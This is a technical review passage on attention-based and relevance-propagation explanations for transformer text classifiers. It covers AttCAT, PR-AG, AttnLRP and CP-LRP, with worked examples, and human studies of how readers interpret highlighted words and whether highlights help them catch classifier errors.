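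Even in a one-layer model, the sign of a word's contribution depends on where we set the zero point for the readouts. Attention weights sum to 1, so we can add 2 to every readout and subtract 2 from the output layer's constant without changing any prediction. In "great but dull", the readouts become 3, 2 and 0, and the score is still 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 − 2 = −0.3. But the words' contributions to the positive score become 1.5, 0.2 and 0. "Dull" appears to have no effect, and the constant is the only term that favors the negative label.

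A possible solution is to use α_t(r_t − f) instead, with any constant included in each readout. This is the gradient of the class score with respect to the similarity score before softmax. It gives 0.65, 0.03 and −0.68 in both versions of the model, and its sign always matches the effect of removing the token from the weighted sum. However, it compares each word with the average of the text instead of with zero.

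In a deep transformer, the gradient of the class score with respect to an attention weight in layer 3 accounts for the later layers, but only for a very small change in that weight. The vector at that position may also contain information from other words. In that case, multiplying attention by its gradient shows whether slightly more attention to the mixture would raise the class score, which does not establish whether a particular word counted for the class.

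In *On Exploring Attention-based Explanation for Transformer Models in Text Classification* (2021), Liu, Le and colleagues concluded that attention weights make poor relevance scores mainly because they don't show whether a word counts for or against the predicted class. They proposed two methods, AGrad and RePAGrad, that turn the weights into signed scores. An earlier paper, *Paying Attention to Attention for Explanation*, used the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights to find both supporting words and "inhibitor" words.

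On transformers and BERT text classifiers, AGrad and RePAGrad did significantly better than existing methods on faithfulness and consistency. Explanations are consistent if they are similar within a class and different between classes. Consistency is weaker evidence than faithfulness, because explanations can differ between classes without showing what the model used. Both methods were slightly less resilient than raw attention to changes that shouldn't affect the model.

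### AttCAT

AttCAT uses the vectors that the attention weights apply to, as well as the weights. Qiang, Pan and colleagues, in *AttCAT*, multiply the vector at each position by the gradient of the class score with respect to that vector. They then multiply the result by the token's attention weight, average over heads, and add up the layers:

$$\text{AttCAT}_i = \sum_{l} \text{mean}_{\text{heads}}\left(\alpha_i^l \;(\nabla h_i^l \odot h_i^l)\right).$$

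Here h is the output of layer l at position i, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The score can be negative, and because h includes what the residual connection carries forward, it can also reflect information that didn't pass through attention.

AttCAT gave "not" a score of 0.72 and "like" −0.37 in "I do not like this movie", which the model classified as negative. Both signs look sensible. But "this" got −0.27 and "movie" got −0.14, which together outweigh "like", and there is no obvious reason for either to count against a negative label.

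Qiang and colleagues found that on five of six data sets, removing AttCAT's top words lowered BERT's confidence more than removing those chosen by other methods. On IMDB, the average fall (AOPC) was 0.53 for AttCAT, 0.30 for raw attention and 0.42 for the method of Chefer and colleagues. On QQP, where the task is to recognise questions with the same meaning, AttCAT scored 0.139, slightly below raw attention at 0.143.

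They also compared the word rankings for the predicted class with those for the other classes. On SST-2, the rank correlation was 0.02 for AttCAT and 0.96 for a method that applies relevance propagation only to the last layer, so AttCAT clearly depends more on the class. But if two classes have opposite scores, a good signed explanation should reverse the ranking and give a correlation of −1. AttCAT may have missed −1 because their formula compares lists of token positions instead of the scores themselves, which also makes a value near zero difficult to interpret.

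Adding up the scores across layers is another weakness, because each layer's vectors carry forward much of the same evidence and the sum may count it repeatedly. In the last layer, the scores for all the words in the example are zero because a [CLS] classifier discards every final vector except [CLS], so the gradients of the discarded vectors have to be zero. Qiang and colleagues attribute the small scores in deep layers to vectors becoming more alike, but the zeros in the last layer don't require that explanation.

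### A comparison on text classifiers

Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026), in *PR-XAI*, retested these methods on BERT-sized text classifiers and added their own. Their best version, PR-AG, multiplies attention weights by their gradients, sets negative products to zero, and averages the heads. It then connects the tokens of neighbouring layers in a graph and ranks them with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. A token scores highly if it is strongly connected to other high-scoring tokens.

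The table shows the average drop in the predicted class's probability after masking between 10 and 90 per cent of the tokens, starting with those that scored highest.

| Word scores | Can show words against the class | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | no | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Chefer and colleagues | no | 0.399 | 0.355 | 0.411 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
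| AttCAT | yes | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.427 | 0.387 |
| PR-AG | no | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.402 |
| LIME | yes | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.361 | 0.358 | 0.349 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

Every method that uses gradients did better than raw attention, but by less than the original AttCAT results suggested. AttCAT's lead over raw attention on IMDB was 0.23 in its own paper and 0.04 here. The two papers removed words in different ways, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

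PR-AG has the highest score of the six on every data set, but it can't show that a word counts against the prediction. In "great but dull", it would leave "great" pale because the product for the negative class is below zero. That is better than making "great" the darkest word, but a reader couldn't tell that "great" opposed the label, since "but" would be pale too. Azarkhalili and colleagues also limit the method to models such as BERT that read in both directions. In a left-to-right model, the connections run in only one direction, so later tokens would get too much of the score.

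### Relevance propagation through the whole network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), on which BiLRP builds, gives signed scores for a chosen class if it starts from that class's score. LRP is difficult to apply to a transformer because attention multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the text, so it isn't obvious how to divide the relevance between them.

Chefer and colleagues pass relevance through the layers and combine it with attention gradients. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that the result approximates an average of squared relevance, so the scores no longer add up to the class score as they do in ordinary LRP. The later version of Chefer's method relies on positive products of attention and gradient, so it ignores evidence against the class.

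*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and normalisation as the main reasons plain gradients give unreliable explanations. Its method, now known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, as the transformer version of BiLRP does, and assigns all the relevance to the value vectors. In the one-layer classifier, each word's relevance is then exactly α_t r_t. For the positive score of "great but dull", this gives 0.5 for "great", 0 for "but" and −0.8 for "dull".

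Achtibat and colleagues wanted to include the weights as well. AttnLRP sends half of the relevance to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. It passes the second half back through softmax with a linear approximation, and then divides it equally between queries and keys. In the one-layer classifier, token t ends up with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha_t r_t + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\alpha_t s_t\,(r_t - f),$$

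not counting what [CLS] receives through its query. The second term is the one that reversed the signs in gradient times input, with half as much influence relative to the first. In the case with negative similarity scores, "great" would get only 0.02 and "dull" −0.13. The signs are right, but the two terms almost cancel for "great".

Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than other methods on several language and vision transformers, including LLaMA 2, and took about as much computation as one backward pass. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested it on BERT text classifiers. The first two columns below give the correlation with leave-one-out. The other two give the difference between removing the lowest-ranked words first and removing the highest-ranked words first. A larger difference is better.

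| Method | SST, leave-one-out | IMDB, leave-one-out | SST, removal | IMDB, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Both versions of LRP did far better than rollout and integrated gradients. CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than the other version on SST, but the two were almost equal on IMDB. When You and colleagues changed the treatment of softmax in selected layers, the largest gains came from the middle and later ones. They suggest that the linear approximation is poor when attention is spread nearly evenly, because it can then miss a large effect of removing a word.

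You et al. rescaled each set of scores to sum to 1, which reverses every sign if the original sum is negative. This may have lowered some of the correlations, including those for integrated gradients.

They also show that AttnLRP can give two different explanations of the same function. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, equal splitting gives the inputs relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. For two image classifiers that differed only in the order of their matrix multiplications, the AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, even though the classifiers made identical predictions. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients gave both models in each pair the same explanation.

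Other researchers have continued to find parts of the transformer that LRP left out. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations didn't pass relevance through the feed-forward networks. *Revisiting LRP* adds relevance for each token's position, which earlier versions ignored, leaving part of the class score unaccounted for. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that the software records for computing gradients, so it doesn't need new code for each architecture. None of these changes resolves how to divide the relevance of a product between its factors.

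### Should developers use saliency methods instead?

If gradients or relevance have to supply the class and the sign, attention may be an unnecessary starting point. Bastings and Filippova argue against using it to find which words mattered most to a prediction, which is the usual goal of papers that use attention as an explanation. The intended user is usually a developer who wants to understand or improve the model, and who therefore needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods address this goal directly and usually cover the whole path from the words to the class score, whereas an attention weight describes one point along it. Researchers already test attention by comparing it with gradients, so Bastings and Filippova ask why they don't use the gradients instead.

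The success of attention times its gradient and AttCAT supports this argument more than it weakens it, because both methods improve on raw attention by adding the information that saliency methods already use.

Attention may take less computation than other methods, but the saving can be small. Bastings and Filippova point out that computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. That is enough for gradient times input, while integrated gradients and leave-one-out need many passes. Even so, at the speed measured in the Optimus experiments, integrated gradients could process 500 HateXplain posts in a little over three minutes. Speed is a better reason to use attention in a service that has to highlight every text as it arrives, although CP-LRP and AttnLRP also need only about one backward pass.

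A more serious objection is that saliency methods are unreliable, which Bastings and Filippova partly accept. Besides the problem of unusual inputs, they mention that some methods violate reasonable requirements or give strange results. Later evidence has added to these doubts. Gradient times input did no better than random scores on the transformers in the violation test, and integrated gradients did not correlate with leave-one-out on BERT. A developer who replaces attention with an arbitrary saliency method may gain very little.

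But these failures don't make raw attention a better choice. In the comparison by Azarkhalili and colleagues, integrated gradients beat raw attention on all five text data sets, and LIME beat it on four. A saliency method is still the better choice if it keeps the sign and has done well on a similar model. Many papers use the length of the gradient, which has no sign and so can't show whether "great" and "dull" in "great but dull" count for or against the predicted class.

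Other users may have different goals. Bastings and Filippova accept that studying what attention heads do is worthwhile in itself, and the weights are the right thing to look at for that purpose. A highlight can also be useful without accurately explaining the model. In an experiment by Strout and colleagues, which Bastings and Filippova mention, people finished a task faster with highlights from attention trained on human annotations than with highlights from random or ordinary attention.

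Bastings and Filippova see a more basic limit in giving each word a single score, and a signed score has the same limit. Suppose a classifier's positive score is 2 for "like", −0.5 for "not", and −2 for "not like". Adding "like" to an empty text raises the score by 2, so the word counts against a negative label. Adding "like" to "not" lowers the score from −0.5 to −2, so there it counts for the negative label. Whichever colour a highlight gives "like", it will be wrong for one of these comparisons. Some extensions of integrated gradients therefore score pairs of words, which would let a highlight mark "not like" as a unit.

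## What do people conclude from highlighted words?

A highlight can mark the right words, with importance scores of the right size and sign, and still mislead. Readers have to infer what the classifier is doing from the colours, and their conclusions also depend on factors unrelated to the classifier, such as word length.

### How people read a coloured word

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with the words in shades of red. They told the participants that redder words had more influence on a sentiment classifier. For each sentence, the participants rated how important one word was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so any effect of word length on the ratings had to come from the readers.

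Colour had by far the largest effect, so the participants broadly understood the display. But their ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and fell for longer words. Schuff and colleagues suspect the rise comes from the larger coloured area behind a longer word. Participants also rated the same shade lower in long sentences and higher later in the session.

Participants also gave higher ratings to strongly positive and negative words. They seem to have partly answered the easier question of how important each word would be to them. One participant noted that a full stop was red, but saw no reason why it should matter and gave it only 3. This habit makes faithful highlights less effective at exposing a classifier's bad reasons. If a newsgroup classifier relies on "Posting", a reader may discount the dark colour because the word looks irrelevant.

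The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, using a fact-checking task, and with 60 people who saw real integrated-gradients scores for English reviews. Word length affected the ratings in all three experiments. The evidence that sentiment affects ratings is weaker, because the effect did not reappear with integrated gradients and the German experiment did not test it. In attention highlights, summing the scores of a split word's pieces already makes rare words darker, and readers' bias towards longer words can add to this effect.

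Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. When the colours were random, a dark first word in a phrase such as "New York" tended to make the second word seem more important. The same word seemed less important next to an unrelated dark word. When the colours showed SHAP scores, neighbours still influenced the ratings, but within phrases the influence came from the word on the right.

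When "New" is highlighted, readers tend to treat "York" as important too. This isn't entirely wrong, because transformers mix information from neighbouring words, but readers don't know how much the model mixed these two.

### The CLS-A experiment

*Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* (Bhan, Achache and colleagues, 2023) tested whether attention highlights help people label texts. Its method, CLS-A, averages the [CLS] row of the attention matrix across all heads in the last layer. The study applied CLS-A to three DistilBERT classifiers, one for the sentiment of film reviews and two for film genres (horror or comedy, and action or drama).

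The participants worked at a data science consulting firm. The paper gives their number as 100 in one place and 200 in another. Each person labelled 100 texts, with words in shades of blue based on scores from CLS-A, LIME or SHAP, or on random numbers. The researchers set negative LIME and SHAP scores to zero to make them comparable with attention.

| Colouring | Sentiment, seconds | Sentiment, correct (%) | First genre task, seconds | First genre task, correct (%) | Second genre task, seconds | Second genre task, correct (%) |
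|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS-A | 10.52 | 96.1 | 9.13 | 80.9 | 10.85 | 85.9 |
| LIME | 10.83 | 96.4 | 8.72 | 79.1 | 11.25 | 84.9 |
| SHAP | 10.74 | 95.4 | 8.74 | 80.4 | 11.66 | 80.0 |
| Random | 11.21 | 95.2 | 8.79 | 79.9 | 12.28 | 83.0 |

Compared with random colours, CLS-A saved 0.7 seconds per text on sentiment and 1.4 seconds on the second genre task, both statistically significant differences. On the first genre task, it was the slowest of the four on average, but none of the methods differed significantly from random colours. Bhan and colleagues conclude that CLS-A helps about as much as LIME and SHAP and requires less computation.

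However, the experiment didn't include text without highlights. Random colours may distract people, so CLS-A could be better than random colours without being better than no highlighting. The participants also saw only texts that the model had classified correctly, so the results don't cover highlights for wrong labels.

People label a text faster when the highlighted words are the ones they would look for anyway, so labelling speed measures the plausibility of the highlights rather than their faithfulness to the model.

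Eye-tracking offers another way to compare attention with human reading. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) reports that in sentiment classification, the top words by attention and by eye-tracking overlapped by about 50 per cent on one data set and 40 per cent on another, more than with random weights. But a closer match doesn't necessarily mean a better model. In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), similarity to human attention was associated with better performance in recurrent and convolutional networks, but not in the transformer XLNet, which performed best.

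### What medical experts found useful

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research articles by type of study, such as systematic review or randomised trial. An XLNet classifier with an average F1 score of 0.97 suggested a label for each article and gave its probability. Three versions of the interface showed last-layer attention, averaged over heads, as background colour, text brightness or a bar under each word, and a fourth showed plain text.

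The experts rated the helpfulness of the predicted probability above 4 out of 5 on every type of article. They rated the highlighted words much lower, with averages in the paper's comparisons between 2.03 and 2.58 for background colour and text brightness, and between 1.57 and 1.75 for bars.

The experts also reported less mental demand with background colour than with plain text (37 against 46 on a workload questionnaire), but slightly more frustration (30 against 28). These differences are too uncertain to rely on, because there were only five experts and the standard deviations were 16 to 27 points. The study collected the experts' opinions and did not test whether highlights made them faster or more accurate.

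Although people gave bars low ratings, Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length on people's judgements. The designs and tasks differed between the two studies, but together the results suggest that a display people dislike can still give them a more accurate idea of the scores. Users' preferences are therefore not enough to choose a format.

### Accurate highlights that tell the reader little

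Even a reader who perceives every score correctly may learn little about the classifier. One reason is the limit already seen with "not like", that single-word scores don't show how words combine. Even two classifiers that treat negation differently can produce the same highlight. Suppose they give these positive scores, where a score above zero means a positive label:

| Text | Classifier A | Classifier B |
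|---|---|---|
| no words | 0 | −3 |
| not | 0 | 0 |
| bad | −2 | −2 |
| not bad | 1 | 1 |
| good | 2 | 2 |
| not good | −1 | 5 |

Classifier A handles negation. Classifier B only adds a fixed number for each word (3 for "not", 1 for "bad" and 5 for "good") and subtracts 3 from the total. For "not bad", leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 1 − (−2) = 3 and "bad" a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both classifiers. The identical highlights correctly show the effect of removing each word. A reader would probably assume that both classifiers handle negation, but classifier B labels "not good" positive.

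A score for the pair of words can reveal the difference. If f is the positive score, the interaction between "not" and "bad" is

$$f(\text{not bad}) - f(\text{not}) - f(\text{bad}) + f(\text{no words}) .$$

This gives 1 − 0 + 2 + 0 = 3 for classifier A and 1 − 0 + 2 − 3 = 0 for classifier B, which has no interactions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes similar explanations for fact-checking, where a name in the claim matters because it matches a name in the evidence. Highlighting the two names separately doesn't show that they match.

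Some readers notice that highlights leave something out. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people highlights from relevance propagation and written explanations of how fake reviews were detected. One reviewer wrote that they had bought the same product for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday. The written explanation described this contradiction, which a highlight could only suggest by colouring both phrases.

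On average, participants rated written explanations above highlights, by 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanations much better). One participant asked for a short note beside the highlights explaining why the words were relevant.

These ratings don't show that the written explanations were more accurate. A language model wrote them from a prompt that asked for a "convincing, trustworthy" explanation, and Naveed and colleagues did not test whether they reflected how the fake-review classifier made its decisions. The task was also poorly suited to highlights, because real and fake reviews use much the same words.

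A highlight can also be uninformative because it marks the same obvious words whether the prediction is right or wrong. In "a brilliant cast wasted on a dreadful script", a sentiment classifier may well depend on "brilliant" and "dreadful" whichever label it assigns. Highlighting both words would then be faithful to the model, but it wouldn't help a reader decide whether to trust the label.

Highlights can help with that decision only if sensible-looking ones are more common for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Suppose a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of its highlights look sensible whether the prediction is correct or wrong, seeing a sensible one leaves the chance of a correct label at 80 per cent. If the share is still 90 per cent for correct predictions but only 60 per cent for wrong ones, a sensible highlight raises the chance to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.12)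 = 86 per cent, and an odd one lowers it to 50 per cent. Training a highlighter such as ExpNet to mark the words people would pick tends to make sensible highlights as common for wrong predictions as for correct ones.

### Do highlights help people notice mistakes?

The clearest recent evidence comes from highlights that language models write themselves, so it concerns how highlighting affects people, not how good attention weights are. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark the key facts in a question and the matching facts in their answers. They then gave 63 students up to two minutes per answer to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same kind of answers without them.

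| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Correct judgements when the model was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Correct judgements when the model was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

The highlights saved time but made the students more willing to accept an answer. Their accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points when the model's answer was right and fell by 17.4 when it was wrong, so highlights improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75 per cent of the time (17.4/(5.7 + 17.4)).

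Many models exceed that figure, but people would still miss errors. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, these rates imply that people would wrongly reject 14 correct answers out of every 100 answers instead of 19, and accept 4.5 wrong ones instead of 2.8. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer. The students' accuracy also varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points.

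In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found no such effect on classification. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to decide whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied a label that was right 80 per cent of the time, sometimes with highlights or written reasons.

When highlights were added to the label, the tutors' accuracy rose from 70.3 to 70.7 per cent and the other group's from 74.2 to 76.2 per cent, but the effect was not significant. When the label was wrong, the tutors followed it in 66 per cent of cases without highlights and 65 per cent with them. The other group followed it in 76 per cent of cases without highlights and 79 per cent with them. Each person saw only four wrong labels per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Written reasons did significantly increase the tendency to follow wrong labels,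 so the preference for written explanations in the fake-review study calls for caution.

The highlights also nearly doubled the time per decision, from about 6 or 7 seconds to 11 or 13. Nguyen and colleagues' highlights probably saved time by helping people navigate long answers. But a short message of praise takes only a few seconds to read, so colours mostly add more to look at.

Earlier research on fact-checking similarly found that highlighting influential words does little to help people judge claims, but can lead them to rely on an AI system even when it is demonstrably wrong (cited in Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Show me the evidence*).

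Almost none of this work tests attention highlights on misclassified texts. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) offers one small observation from comparing ordinary attention with supervised attention, trained on sentences that people marked as reasons. When both classifiers mislabelled a film review, supervised attention tended to pick sentences that supported the wrong label, while ordinary attention picked more sentences that supported the right one. Ordinary attention's highlights would look less convincing in these cases, but they might prompt a reader to question the label.

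### Highlights as a reading aid

A person who only wants to find the relevant part of a text may not need to know what the classifier relied on. In their main experiment, Strout and colleagues showed crowdworkers two sets of three highlighted sentences from a film review and asked which set better supported the review's label. For 166 correctly classified reviews, the workers preferred the sentences chosen by supervised attention in 43 per cent of cases and those chosen by ordinary attention in 20 per cent, and judged the two equal in 36 per cent. When ordinary attention was compared with random sentences, they preferred ordinary attention in 57 per cent of cases and the random sentences in 16 per cent.

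The supervised highlights picked out opinions more often, whereas ordinary attention often picked descriptions of the plot. Opinions are more useful to someone checking a review's sentiment, whether or not they had more effect on the classifier. The experiment measured only which sentences people preferred, not how fast they worked, although Bastings and Filippova cite it as evidence that supervised attention helps people finish a task faster.

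Annotation studies provide better evidence on speed. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) describes earlier work in which automatically highlighting relevant paragraphs helped people annotate privacy policies faster, with no change in accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research in which good highlights reduced the time and effort needed to classify texts, but poor ones made people less accurate. A reading aid therefore needs to be tested with the people who will use it, against plain text, and on some texts where the wrong passage is highlighted.
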